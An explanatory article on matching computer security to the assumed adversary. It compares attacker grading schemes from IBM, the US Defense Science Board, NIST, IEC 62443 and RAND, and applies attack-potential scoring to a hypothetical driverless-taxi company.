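# Matching computer security to the assumed adversary, from casual tampering to state attack

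## What a threat model is and why the adversary matters

Computer security is the branch of engineering that deals with people who want a system to fail or to serve them instead of its owner. The protection a system needs depends on who those people are. A password and a locked cabinet will keep a bored teenager away from a company's server, but an intelligence service can bribe the administrator who holds the key. Security engineers therefore start with a threat model, a statement of what they are protecting, from whom, and what that adversary wants, knows, can reach and can afford. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that models the attack as well as the defence.

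An asset is something that needs protection. Some assets are valuable in themselves, and others, according to *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), because they guard or lead to something else, as an administrator's password does. Attackers can also gain different degrees of access to an asset. An intruder may be able to read a file with an ordinary user's account and rewrite it with an administrator's. Designers quite often protect the wrong asset. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes a prepayment electricity meter that took tokens from a shop. Its designers protected the amount of credit on each token but not the tariff code, so a customer could make a token that set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour and run the meter almost forever.

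The rest of a threat model describes the adversary's goal, knowledge, access, resources and persistence. The goal may be to make money, steal a secret, play a joke or stop a factory. Knowledge and access are easy to confuse, but *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates them. An attacker may know the inner workings of a machine-learning model without being able to alter anything, or may be able to alter its training data while knowing little else. Research tends to treat both as either present or absent, and the same paper recommends adding cost as a further dimension. Resources include money, equipment, staff and technical expertise, though *ThreatGPT* (2025) lists expertise separately. Persistence is how long the adversary keeps trying after a first failure.

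These attributes change what the defender has to examine. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can interact with it, and *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on chip security, shows how that surface changes with the adversary. An attacker who can only run ordinary software on a device may work from the command prompt, while one with physical access may prefer the debug interface, the port engineers use to inspect a chip. A designer who considers only software attackers can easily leave that port open.

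### Four sources of harm

Accidental faults, such as a disk failure, an operator misreading a screen or lightning hitting a mast, can do enormous damage and recur for as long as the machine runs. But they are not aimed at weak points, which is why testing and spare parts work against them. If two independent components each fail on one day in a thousand, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. An attacker who wants both down can make them fail together on a chosen day. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, uses Anderson and Needham's image to explain that a reliable program has to survive the random errors of "Murphy's computer", while a secure program has to survive Satan's, where an intelligent opponent makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

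Casual tampering is interference by people with little skill, money or persistence, such as pranksters, vandals and curious users. Anderson (2020), in *Who Is the Opponent?*, recalls the pranksters of the dial-up years, who occasionally guessed a password and left a joke message. Such people try what is easy and give up when it takes effort, so a lock or a decent password is usually enough to stop them. They can still do serious damage. The Internet worm of 1988, for example, was a student experiment that spread beyond the lab. People with little skill can also have good access. According to a University of Edinburgh lecture on threat actors (2026), intimate partners know the answers to password-recovery questions, and a person with a grudge may keep trying long after a prankster would stop.

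Opportunistic crime is a business, and it stops when it no longer pays. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition as

E{G} − C > 0,

where E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, failures included, and C is the full cost of finding victims, breaking in and turning access into money. Some attacks are scalable, in that doubling the number of targets adds very little cost. Phishing e-mails and worms belong here, and everybody needs a defence against them. Most attacks take effort for each victim, and then the criminal must first work out who is worth it. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and that one attack in twenty has to succeed for the business to survive. The criminal needs some visible sign that is (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Signs that good are hard to find, so most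 of the people who would make profitable victims escape.

This reasoning applies better to private individuals than to companies. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley observed that targeted attacks need victims whose wealth is both visible and concentrated, and a company fits that description. The later paper only briefly mentions ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and says it works best on people without good backups. Criminals have since found ways to defeat backups. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025, describes criminal groups that aim for immediate impact and deliberately prevent recovery.

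In a targeted operation, a state attacker chooses the victim in advance. State actors are intelligence or military services, or groups working for them, with large budgets, long time horizons and access to spies and supply chains. Anderson describes how the British agency GCHQ broke into Belgacom, Belgium's main telephone company, in 2010–11. The attackers identified three key technical staff and took over their computers when the staff visited sites such as LinkedIn. They then used the employees' privileges to install malware on dozens of servers, including the billing servers, where the attackers could cover their tracks. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access an attacker has taken over, so the three employees had become insiders without knowing it.

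States can also use supply-chain attacks, which reach the target through hardware, software or services that it buys from others. According to Anderson, American agencies have intercepted routers on their way to foreign customers, added surveillance implants and resealed the boxes. States can also pay for zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, which leave even a fully updated machine open to attack.

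An operation like this ends when the service has what it wanted, finds an easier way to get it, or needs its people elsewhere, not because it makes no money. Intruders of all kinds went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before, while The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives 122 days for espionage. The service's main limit is attention. Schneier (2025), in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, assumes that the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, can get into any phone it wants, but adds that it "can target only so many people".

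### Mossad or not-Mossad

*This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a comic column in the magazine of the computing association USENIX, offers a well-known shortcut in which your adversary is either the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, or not the Mossad. Mickens writes that a good password and some caution with unsolicited e-mail will probably be enough against anyone else, but that nothing will stop the Mossad, whose agents will replace your phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone. In a small table of threats and solutions, he lists magical amulets and moving into a submarine among the remedies for the Mossad.

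Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, uses the joke to criticize his colleagues for studying exotic attacks, such as taking control of a pacemaker by radio, while ordinary people still have no good way to generate strong passwords that they can remember. Herley's calculation supports him. Even if the world had two million cyber-criminals, its two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Most accounts survive because nobody singles them out, and a few simple habits give their owners most of the protection they need.

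When Schneier (2015) reposted the passage in *Mickens on Security*, a number of readers objected to it, and others told them to find a sense of humour. One reader asked about the people in the middle, who were of no interest to intelligence services but were still harmed by poor security, and named Sony and Target as examples. A customer's careful habits give little protection when the company that holds the data loses it. Mickens's table includes organised criminals, but only as people who send spam from a stolen e-mail account, which makes them very different from the groups in Mandiant's report.

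The table omits insiders. According to the Edinburgh lecture, preventive controls do not work against a malicious insider. The standard example is Edward Snowden, a system administrator at the NSA who reportedly took more than 50,000 classified documents out of a facility in Hawaii on a memory stick.

Some organisations are in the position that Mickens treats as hopeless. Belgacom could not avoid being of interest to GCHQ, and neither could Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, which GCHQ and the NSA hacked for the keys to the traffic of hundreds of millions of phones. Telling such a company that nothing can be done is poor advice and too pessimistic. Green (2021) argued against this pessimism in *A Case Against Security Nihilism*, after newspapers reported on Pegasus, phone spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that could infect a fully updated iPhone. Green concedes that no vendor can stop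 every attacker with that much money. But a leaked list of alleged targets ran to more than 50,000 phone numbers, and a business can operate at that scale only while its methods of attack are cheap enough to risk losing. If Apple and Google make attacks more expensive and more likely to be discovered, fewer governments will be able to afford them. Green does not estimate how far the cost would have to rise, but the argument applies to any attacker with a budget, including every state.

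Anderson warns that spies' tools quite often end up with criminals sooner or later, so a defender who only needs to worry about criminals today has some reason to watch what spies are using.

### Two errors of matching

A designer can overestimate or underestimate the adversary. Underestimating it leaves protection too weak for the actual attacker. Many websites reach their readers through content delivery networks, companies that serve web pages from machines close to the reader. According to Anderson, Snowden pointed out in 2015 that encryption covered the link between the reader and the network, but not the link between the network and the website unless the website paid extra, which most did not. The connection looked secure to readers, and it was good enough against casual snooping, but it did not protect against a state that could read traffic on the internet's main cables.

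The usual precaution is defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that one failure does not give the attacker everything. A firewall, another example from the Edinburgh lecture, does not stop someone who knows a flaw in it, but a further barrier behind it might. Independence matters because three products that accept the same administrator's password amount to a single layer against anyone who has that password.

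The opposite error is adding protection that brings expense and inconvenience but no benefit. Anderson and Needham repair a login procedure in which an attacker who controls the network could swap one user's reply for another's. They admit the repair may be overkill in some applications, because such an attacker could wait for the login to finish and then take over the session. Whether the extra step is worth having depends on what the attacker can do afterwards.

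Anderson writes that no one can protect a complex system against all possible threats and still expect useful work from it at a reasonable cost. Herley's objection to aiming for perfection is more logical than financial: if the attacker is sure to try everything, blocking nine attacks out of ten protects the system no better than blocking none, so the designer has no basis for choosing among defences. A threat model provides that basis when it names an adversary with limited resources.

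### A driverless-taxi company

Imagine a company that runs driverless taxis in a large city. Its vehicles drive and park on public streets. A remote command server sends them routes and can order them to stop. Each vehicle has a perception model, a neural network that turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of the cars, people and signs nearby.

Anyone can walk up to a vehicle, and the likely attackers are pranksters, vandals, thieves and passengers who want a free ride. Most of them can interfere with only one car at a time. Sturdy sensors, locked ports and a way to stop safely protect against most of what they do. Cryptography can't prevent someone from blocking a car by standing in the road. The company pays for each measure once per vehicle, so the cost of an expensive one multiplies across the fleet.

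The server attracts different attackers. A ransomware gang may want to shut down the whole service and demand a ransom to restore it. A dismissed engineer may still have a working account. An intelligence service may want to follow one passenger or block the city's roads on a day of its choosing, and it may get in through a software supplier. A single break-in to the server can affect every taxi at once. But the company has only one server to guard, so it can take precautions that would be excessive for a car door.

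The perception model faces two separate dangers. An attacker may show it an adversarial example, an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, such as a modified road sign. Passwords and firewalls don't prevent this attack, because it arrives as ordinary camera input. An attacker may also steal the model weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a competitor could avoid the cost of training its own, and a saboteur could test altered signs on it in private.

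A single grade of protection for the whole company would therefore be too weak for some parts, too strong for others, or both. Protection designed to stop vandals would leave the server open to a gang or a state, while applying state-level protection everywhere would mean spending a fortune on door locks. Formal scales of attackers make these judgements easier to compare, but the company still has to apply them to each part, and some parts overlap. The perception model has to run inside the car, so every taxi at the kerb carries a copy of the weights. If a thief steals a taxi for its wheels, the company loses a vehicle. But a thief who wants the weights can take the same taxi to a workshop and spend months on its computer, so a chip inside the car may need much stronger protection than the car around it.

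## How adversaries are graded

A grade reduces a threat model's description of an adversary, which can be long, to a number or a name, so that a supplier and a customer can more easily agree on how strong security should be. Seven things can go into a grade: the attacker's money, people, time, expertise, existing access, existing tools, and willingness to take risks.

An adversary can sometimes substitute one resource for another. Money buys expertise, for example. The Defense Science Board, an independent panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that ready-made attack toolkits cost between $40 and $4,000, and that almost anyone could use one against a known flaw that the owner had not fixed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of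 a device. Access can replace nearly everything else, as it did for Edward Snowden.

An adversary's willingness to take risks is harder to grade. An intelligence service can usually manage a burglary or a bribe, but an agent's arrest abroad does it far more harm than a failed phishing e-mail, so it may be unwilling to try either against a particular target.

### IBM's classes and the Pentagon's tiers

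*Transaction Security System* (Abraham, Dolan, Double and Stevens, 1991), an IBM paper on security hardware for banks, sorted possible attackers into three classes that engineers still use. Class I attackers are "clever outsiders", who are often very intelligent but don't know the system well. They have only moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit an existing weakness. Class II attackers are "knowledgeable insiders", who have specialist training and often very good instruments, and may have access to most of the system. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists, analyse the system in depth and design sophisticated attacks with the most advanced tools. They may recruit Class II insiders.

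These classes suit hardware, where a lot depends on whether the attacker can work on the device in a laboratory. They are less useful for distinguishing among the most capable attackers, because a rich criminal gang and a superpower's intelligence service both belong in Class III.

The Defense Science Board made finer distinctions, mainly according to how attackers come by the flaws they use. Its six tiers form three pairs.

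- **Tiers I and II use known flaws.** Tier I attackers depend on other people's malicious code and often want to brag as much as to do damage. Tier II attackers can write their own tools, but only for flaws that are already public.
- **Tiers III and IV find new flaws.** Tier III attackers often steal personal and corporate data to sell to other criminals. Tier IV consists of larger, well-funded professional teams, which may be criminal or belong to a state.
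- **Tiers V and VI create flaws.** Tier V states tamper with commercial products during design or manufacture, or on the way to the customer. Tier VI states combine this with all their other military and intelligence methods, including bribery and blackmail, and can run many such operations at once.

The Board said that reaching the top two tiers takes billions of dollars and years of work, and named the United States, China and Russia as examples of the few countries with the resources to do so.

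Its example of creating a flaw dates from the Cold War. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM electric typewriters with a Soviet modification reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The typewriters had no software flaws to discover, so Soviet technicians had to add a flaw to the hardware. They replaced a metal bar inside each machine with one that looked the same but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. American engineers had never seen the circuit design, and the United States learned of the modification only through a tip from another country's intelligence service.

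A tier marks the most an attacker can do. The Board observes that high-tier attackers use the lowest-level method that works, which hides them among ordinary attacks and keeps their better methods secret. A crude phishing e-mail may therefore come from a high-tier attacker. States may also use outside groups as proxies, which can give a middle-tier gang access to high-tier tools.

### Scales for risk assessors and factories

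The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more general scale in *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which practitioners call SP 800-30. It grades an adversary's capability from very low to very high according to expertise, resources and opportunities. All three are very limited at the lowest grade and limited at the next, and an adversary at either grade can support a single successful attack. A moderate adversary can support several. An adversary graded high has sophisticated expertise and significant resources, and can coordinate its attacks. One graded very high can also create its own opportunities and attack continuously.

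Assessors may write these grades as numbers from 0 to 100. The Moderate grade covers 21 to 79, more than half of the scale, so scores of 30 and 60 have the same description.

NIST has separate scales for intent and targeting. An adversary with very low intent wants to deface or disrupt something and doesn't mind being noticed, while one with high intent wants to stay in the system undetected so that it can later damage the organisation's main work. The targeting scale runs from attackers with no particular victim in mind to those who persistently pursue one organisation, including specific employees and suppliers. An assessor can therefore record that a foreign intelligence service is extremely capable but has no interest in the organisation.

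Factories and power companies use a different scale, from IEC 62443, a family of standards for the computers that run industrial machinery. According to ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from an industry alliance, the part that sets out system requirements by security level dates from 2013. The IEC, the international body that helps to develop the standards, explains that the levels match countermeasures to the strength of a potential adversary. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a short guide for industrial engineers, gives the descriptions:

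- **IEC SL1:** "casual or coincidental violation", which takes in accidents as well as idle interference.
- **IEC SL2:** intentional violation by simple means, with low resources, generic skills and low motivation.
- **IEC SL3:** intentional violation by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation.
- **IEC SL4:** the same means and skills as at IEC SL3, but with extended resources and high motivation.

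The standard's descriptions contain no figures, so two engineers can easily disagree about where moderate resources end and extended ones begin. Resources and motivation also rise together in the descriptions, though in real people they often don't. For example, a control-room engineer with a grudge has specialist skills and high motivation but hardly any money, and so fits none of the four descriptions.

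PERA also objects that a company can't easily compare a risk described by the attacker's skill with the other risks it pays to prevent. Many corporations therefore grade risks by consequence, from a nuisance alarm to a death or the destruction of major equipment. This makes budgeting easier, because losses have a price, but it leaves out the adversary. An explosion gets the same grade whether it was caused by a worn valve, which maintenance can prevent, or by a foreign saboteur, whom maintenance won't stop.

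### RAND's operational capacities

RAND drew up five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to help AI companies protect their model weights. It consulted experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. Each grade covers operations with up to roughly the following people, time and money.

- **OC1, amateur attempts:** one person with some limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The attacker has no existing infrastructure, such as servers to attack from, and no access to the target organisation. Skilled hackers also belong here when they attack everyone at random.
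- **OC2, professional opportunistic efforts:** one broadly capable person, several weeks and up to $10,000, with personal infrastructure but no access.
- **OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats:** ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, with major infrastructure but no access. The grade also includes insiders, who have far less money and expertise but significant access.
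- **OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions:** 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations, with a year and up to $10 million. They have vast infrastructure and state help such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year.
- **OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions:** 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, with several years and up to $1 billion. They use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Only a handful of operations reach this grade.

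Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND report about protecting research ideas, kept these definitions word for word.

The grades apply to operations rather than organisations. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks and as OC3 when it devotes months to one victim. An intelligence service counts as OC4 or OC5 depending on how badly it wants something. A defender using the scale therefore has to estimate both how good the attacker is and how much the attacker values the target.

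Other researchers have borrowed the figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses OC1 for an amateur who defrauds businesses by e-mail, OC2 for data thieves who buy stolen passwords and OC3 for a ransomware gang. It loosens the definitions a little, and OC2 becomes a group of one to three people.

The table lines up the five scales by their wording. The match is rough, especially in the middle, where several grades could go a row higher or lower.

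| Typical attacker | IBM class | US defense tier | NIST capability | IEC level | RAND capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur or casual meddler | I: clever outsider | I: other people's tools, known flaws | Very low | IEC SL1: casual or coincidental | OC1: 1 person, days, $1,000 |
| Lone professional | I | II: own tools, known flaws | Low | IEC SL2: simple means, low resources | OC2: 1 person, weeks, $10,000 |
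| Criminal gang | III: funded organisation | III–IV: finds new flaws | Moderate | IEC SL3: sophisticated means, moderate resources | OC3: 10 people, months, $1 million |
| Insider acting alone | II: knowledgeable insider | No tier of its own | Depends on access | No clear match | OC3: little money, significant access |
| State, routine operation | III | IV–V: finds or creates flaws | High | IEC SL4: sophisticated means, extended resources | OC4: 100 people, a year, $10 million |
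| State, top priority | III | VI: creates flaws, uses every method at scale | Very high | IEC SL4 | OC5: 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

### What one more attack costs

Security people often judge how hard an attack is by its price. RAND cites the example of a $500,000 estimate for buying or developing a way to run code on someone else's computer through the Chrome browser. That price should deter an attacker who would have to pay it for a single job against a target worth $50,000. But state services routinely develop such tools and use them many times, so each additional attack costs them much less than developing the tool did.

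Suppose that a tool costs F to develop and m to use once, and that the service uses it in n operations. The average cost of an operation is

F/n + m.

Once the service has spent F on the tool, however, attacking another target costs only m. If F is $500,000 and m is $5,000, the price of the tool overstates the cost of the next attack by a factor of 100.

There is one further cost, because each use may expose the flaw, and the tool loses most of its value once the vendor fixes it. If p is the chance of exposure in one operation and V is what the tool is still worth to its owner, the marginal cost becomes

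m + pV.

With a 2% chance of exposure and a tool still worth $500,000, this adds $10,000 and brings the total to $15,000, or 3% of the original price. The $50,000 target is worth attacking after all. The same term explains why high-tier attackers try cheap methods first. Green's argument about phone spyware is also about this term, since a vendor who makes attacks more likely to be discovered raises p.

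A well-funded intelligence service probably knows of several unreported flaws at a time. RAND expects this of capable attackers because many of them find flaws years before anyone reports them, and because it counts 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, software that protects a large share of internet traffic.

The budgets in the OC grades need the same care, because they cover a specific operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people is $100,000 each for a year, which would cover little more than salaries. At OC3 the budget is also $100,000 each, but for only several months. The state operation is therefore no better funded per person than the gang. Its advantages are more people, more time and, above all, the infrastructure and legal cover that the state has already paid for.

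Confusing a criminal group's total resources with its spending per victim can make the group look irrational. The ransomware gang in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has about ten people and resources of around $1 million, and seeks an average ransom of about $100,000. If it spent $1 million on each victim, it would lose about $900,000 per attack even when the victim paid. The $1 million makes sense only as the gang's total resources, which it spreads over many victims.

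### Several qualities on one line

RAND acknowledges that its single scale simplifies differences in attackers' funding, expertise, numbers, access and infrastructure. It defines each grade to include every capacity of the grades below it. This makes the scale easy to use, and it is roughly right for outsiders, since an intelligence service can do most of what a hobbyist can.

Grading works less well for insiders, such as the driverless-taxi company's dismissed engineer, whose account still works. IBM's classes put the engineer in the middle, as a knowledgeable insider. The Defense Science Board grades adversaries by their ability to find or create flaws, so the engineer may belong in its Tier I, because someone with a password doesn't need a flaw. Insiders appear in the Board's scheme mainly as people whom a Tier VI state has bribed or blackmailed. On NIST's scales, the engineer might have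 low capability but would certainly score high on targeting. RAND's scale puts the engineer in OC3, alongside a gang of ten professionals with a million dollars.

RAND grouped insiders with gangs in OC3 because robust protection against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The grade therefore reflects how much the defender must invest as well as how strong the attacker is. A company could spend that amount on stopping one group and still be vulnerable to the other, so RAND's recommended protections for this grade cover both.

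The mixture also affects RAND's ratings of how feasible each method of attack is. The OC3 score for each method reflects whichever member of the group is best at it, so together the scores describe an attacker with both an employee's access and a gang's software. A gang that bribes an employee comes close to this, but most gangs and most disgruntled employees are weaker.

One remedy is to rate each quality separately. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. The proposal is for developers who test whether their AI models would help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and who often don't make clear which attacker they have in mind. Six attributes would describe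 an individual adversary, such as the dismissed engineer, much better than a single grade does. But a short scale is better for writing a standard, because even three tiers for each attribute would give 3⁶ = 729 possible profiles, too many to write a separate set of protections for each.

The IEC allows part of a plant to have seven separate security levels, one for each kind of requirement, so it can need strong protection against tampering but little for confidentiality. However, the attacker descriptions behind those levels still combine skill, money and motivation.

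Capability is also a poor guide to intent. The Defense Science Board divides a threat into capability and intent, but its tiers record only capability, and none of Zhang's six attributes is a motive. A superpower could break into a village bakery's computer, but it would make no sense for the bakery to prepare for that. An ex-partner with little skill may try to break into someone's computer every week for a year. NIST can record both cases because it rates capability and intent on separate scales. A defender using any of the other schemes has to ask separately who would want to attack, because a high grade alone is no reason to expect an attack.

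### Thin evidence at the top

The experts who advised RAND largely agreed about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 could do, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. They gave similar answers on ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords or exploiting software flaws, and very different ones on spying, physical break-ins and supply-chain attacks. Some thought the protections RAND designed against gangs and insiders would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's scores are a rough centre of these opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so a score for OC5 deserves less trust than the same score for OC1.

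Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split when they consulted twenty experts in 2025. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were necessary or worth the money. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered such measures essential against states. Each group may have been describing the attacks it had seen.

Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most advanced intruders also go undiscovered for years. Counting only publicly known attacks therefore underestimates what states do. To reduce this bias, RAND accepted a few attack methods on the word of several experts, without public evidence. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the testimony, and people who spend their careers on the most sophisticated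 attacks may overestimate how common they are.

Published figures can partly test the claim about OC4. A state that ran 100 OC4 operations in a year, each at the full $10 million, would spend $1 billion. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that American spy agencies carried out 231 such operations in 2011. So the richest state could at least afford OC4 operations at that rate. These totals don't show how large any single operation was, and they are little help with OC5.

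Even where the attacker's figures are sound, they describe only the attacker and leave out how well the defence performs. RAND's second security level is for systems that can "likely thwart" most OC2 attacks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND gives no probability for "likely". The chance of a breach also rises with the number of attempts. If a system stops 95% of attacks at a given grade, and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give the attackers a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

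## Turning a grade into required protections

An engineer who knows that the likely attacker is a criminal gang still has to decide whether a server needs a second login check or a controller needs a tamper-resistant chip. Governments and industries have written several procedures for deriving a list of requirements from the assumed attacker. Depending on the procedure, the starting point is how far an organisation trusts its own users, how much effort an attack takes, how strong an intruder each part of a factory should withstand, or what kind of armed group might raid a nuclear plant.

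### The Pentagon's subtraction

In the 1980s the US Defense Department wanted people with different security clearances to be able to share a computer. The danger was that a user with a low clearance would reach data meant for others. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) measures that danger with a subtraction:

risk index = Rmax − Rmin.

Rmax is the rating of the most sensitive data on the system, and Rmin is the rating of the least-cleared user. A user with no clearance rates 0, one with a Secret clearance 3, and one with a Top Secret clearance 4 or 5, depending on how thorough their background check was. Unclassified data rates 0, Secret data 3 and Top Secret data 5. Top Secret data rates two points above Secret because its loss would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, rather than "serious damage". Both scales go up to 7, for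 material that requires special authorisation on top of a clearance.

Suppose a system holds Top Secret data and its least-cleared users have Secret clearances. The index is 5 − 3 = 2, and the Center's table gives B2 as the minimum class. The classes come from the department's evaluation criteria for trusted computers, and each one adds to the class before it.

| Risk index | Minimum class, open environment | What the class adds | Minimum class, closed environment |
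|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2 | Individual logins and a record of each user's actions | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | Labels on data, and access rules that follow the labels | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | A protective core built on a formal security policy, and a search for hidden channels that could leak data | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | A core small enough to analyse and test | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | Formal verification of the design | B3 |
| 5 | None adequate | – | Disputed |
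| 6–7 | None adequate | – | None adequate |

An environment is closed if the application developers have sufficient clearances and someone controls every change to the software, which makes malicious code unlikely. Otherwise it is open, and the system has to withstand attacks from its own applications as well as from its users.

If the owner of the example system lets in a single user with no clearance, the index rises from 2 to 5. The Center considered an index of 5 in an open environment beyond the technology of the time, so the owner would have to add physical barriers, vetting or administrative controls. Two documents that the Center published on the same day disagree about closed environments. The requirements list no adequate class, while the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) allows A1.

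People who only receive a system's output also count as users. The rationale describes a system with Secret data and some users who have only Confidential clearances, which gives an index of 1 and requires class B1. If the system also sends unchecked reports to uncleared people, the index rises to 3. The owner then has to buy a much stronger system or employ someone to check the reports first.

The DoD Computer Security Center acknowledged that other factors affect risk, including the severity of the threat, but used only the index because managers could apply it uniformly. Two computers with the same index therefore have the same minimum class, even if a foreign intelligence service has singled out one and nobody wants to attack the other. Clearance is also a poor substitute for assessing the adversary, because an administrator cleared for Top Secret data, as Edward Snowden was, does not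 raise the index of a Top Secret system.

### Scoring the effort of an attack

Product testers measure the attack instead of the user. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, uses a score called attack potential, which adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires. The buyer's needs determine which of seven assurance levels a product should meet, and the level sets the score that the product has to withstand. According to a guide from IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, a product fails at the three lowest levels if testers find a working attack that scores 9 or less, and at the fourth if they find one that scores 13 or less.

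In one of IPA's examples, an expert takes up to two weeks to adapt an attack tool from the internet. The time scores 2, the expertise 6 and the modified tool 4, for a total of 12, so the product passes at the third level and fails at the fourth. In another example, a tool on the internet works without changes, so a reasonably skilled person can break in within a day. The total falls to 3, and the product, though unchanged, fails at all four levels. IPA therefore tells evaluators to use current information and not to rely on experience with similar products.

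A certificate covers only attackers up to the chosen strength. According to FMV, the Swedish defence agency responsible for certification, an evaluation against attackers with Basic potential does not cover attacks that need Moderate potential, two bands higher. The Common Criteria (2022) testing method also includes evaluations against Moderate and High attackers, but even the strictest evaluation excludes the fifth band, Beyond High.

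Carmakers use almost the same points under ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) gives the standard's example values, and the table below applies them to two attacks on the driverless-taxi company.

In the attack on a parked taxi, a thief wants a secret key that every car in the fleet shares. The thief uses a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply that can make a chip skip an instruction, such as the check that keeps its memory locked. The points are those Breier and Hou assign to an attacker who follows a published method but has to take the computer out of another person's car and put it back unnoticed.

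In the attack on the command server, an outsider searches the company's own software for an unknown flaw that would let them order every taxi to stop. The points are estimates for an imaginary server.

| Factor | Possible points | Parked taxi | Command server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 1 | 17 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 3 | 6 |
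| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **18** | **30** |

A higher total means a more difficult attack. The standard rates an attack's feasibility as high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24 and very low from 25. The glitch therefore starts at medium feasibility, and the search for a server flaw rates very low. Engineers then combine feasibility with the damage to get a risk value from 1 to 5. Stopping a whole fleet in traffic could kill people, so the damage is severe, but the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of only 2 because the attack's feasibility is very low.

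A dismissed engineer whose account still works could attack more easily. Logging in takes less than a day (0) and some skill (3). The engineer needs confidential knowledge of the commands (7) but only an ordinary laptop (0), and has unlimited access (0). The total is 10, which makes the attack highly feasible and raises the risk value to 5. Where several attacks lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest. The company should therefore close old accounts first, since better server code would not change the rating.

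The points vary between versions of the method. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while Breier and Hou give 17. That difference alone would reduce the server's total from 30 to 23 and raise the attack's feasibility rating from very low to low.

### How assumptions change the score

Ten of the parked taxi's 18 points come from the difficulty of working on someone else's car. A thief who buys the same computer from a scrapped taxi can work on it at home for as long as it takes. This removes those 10 points and leaves 8, so the attack becomes highly feasible.

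Breier and Hou show how much such assumptions can change an attack's score. Their example uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a car computer's check on new software. The attack scores 27 before anyone has published a method, even with unlimited access. Once a method is public, the attack scores 21 for a stranger who must get access to someone else's car, 15 for a workshop employee and 11 for the owner. The same attack on the same chip can therefore receive any of the four ratings.

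ISO/SAE 21434 also offers two simpler methods, which give stable answers but ignore the quality of the chip. One rates every attack that needs physical access as very low. The other uses part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws, and multiplies four weights:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U.

The weights stand for the attacker's route to the target (V), the attack's complexity (C), the privileges it needs (P) and whether a user has to do something (U). Physical access sets V at 0.20, and the other three weights multiply to 0.556 at most, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Any score up to 1.05 is rated very low, so a fleet-wide key exposed through an open debug port gets the same rating as a key inside a carefully tested security chip.

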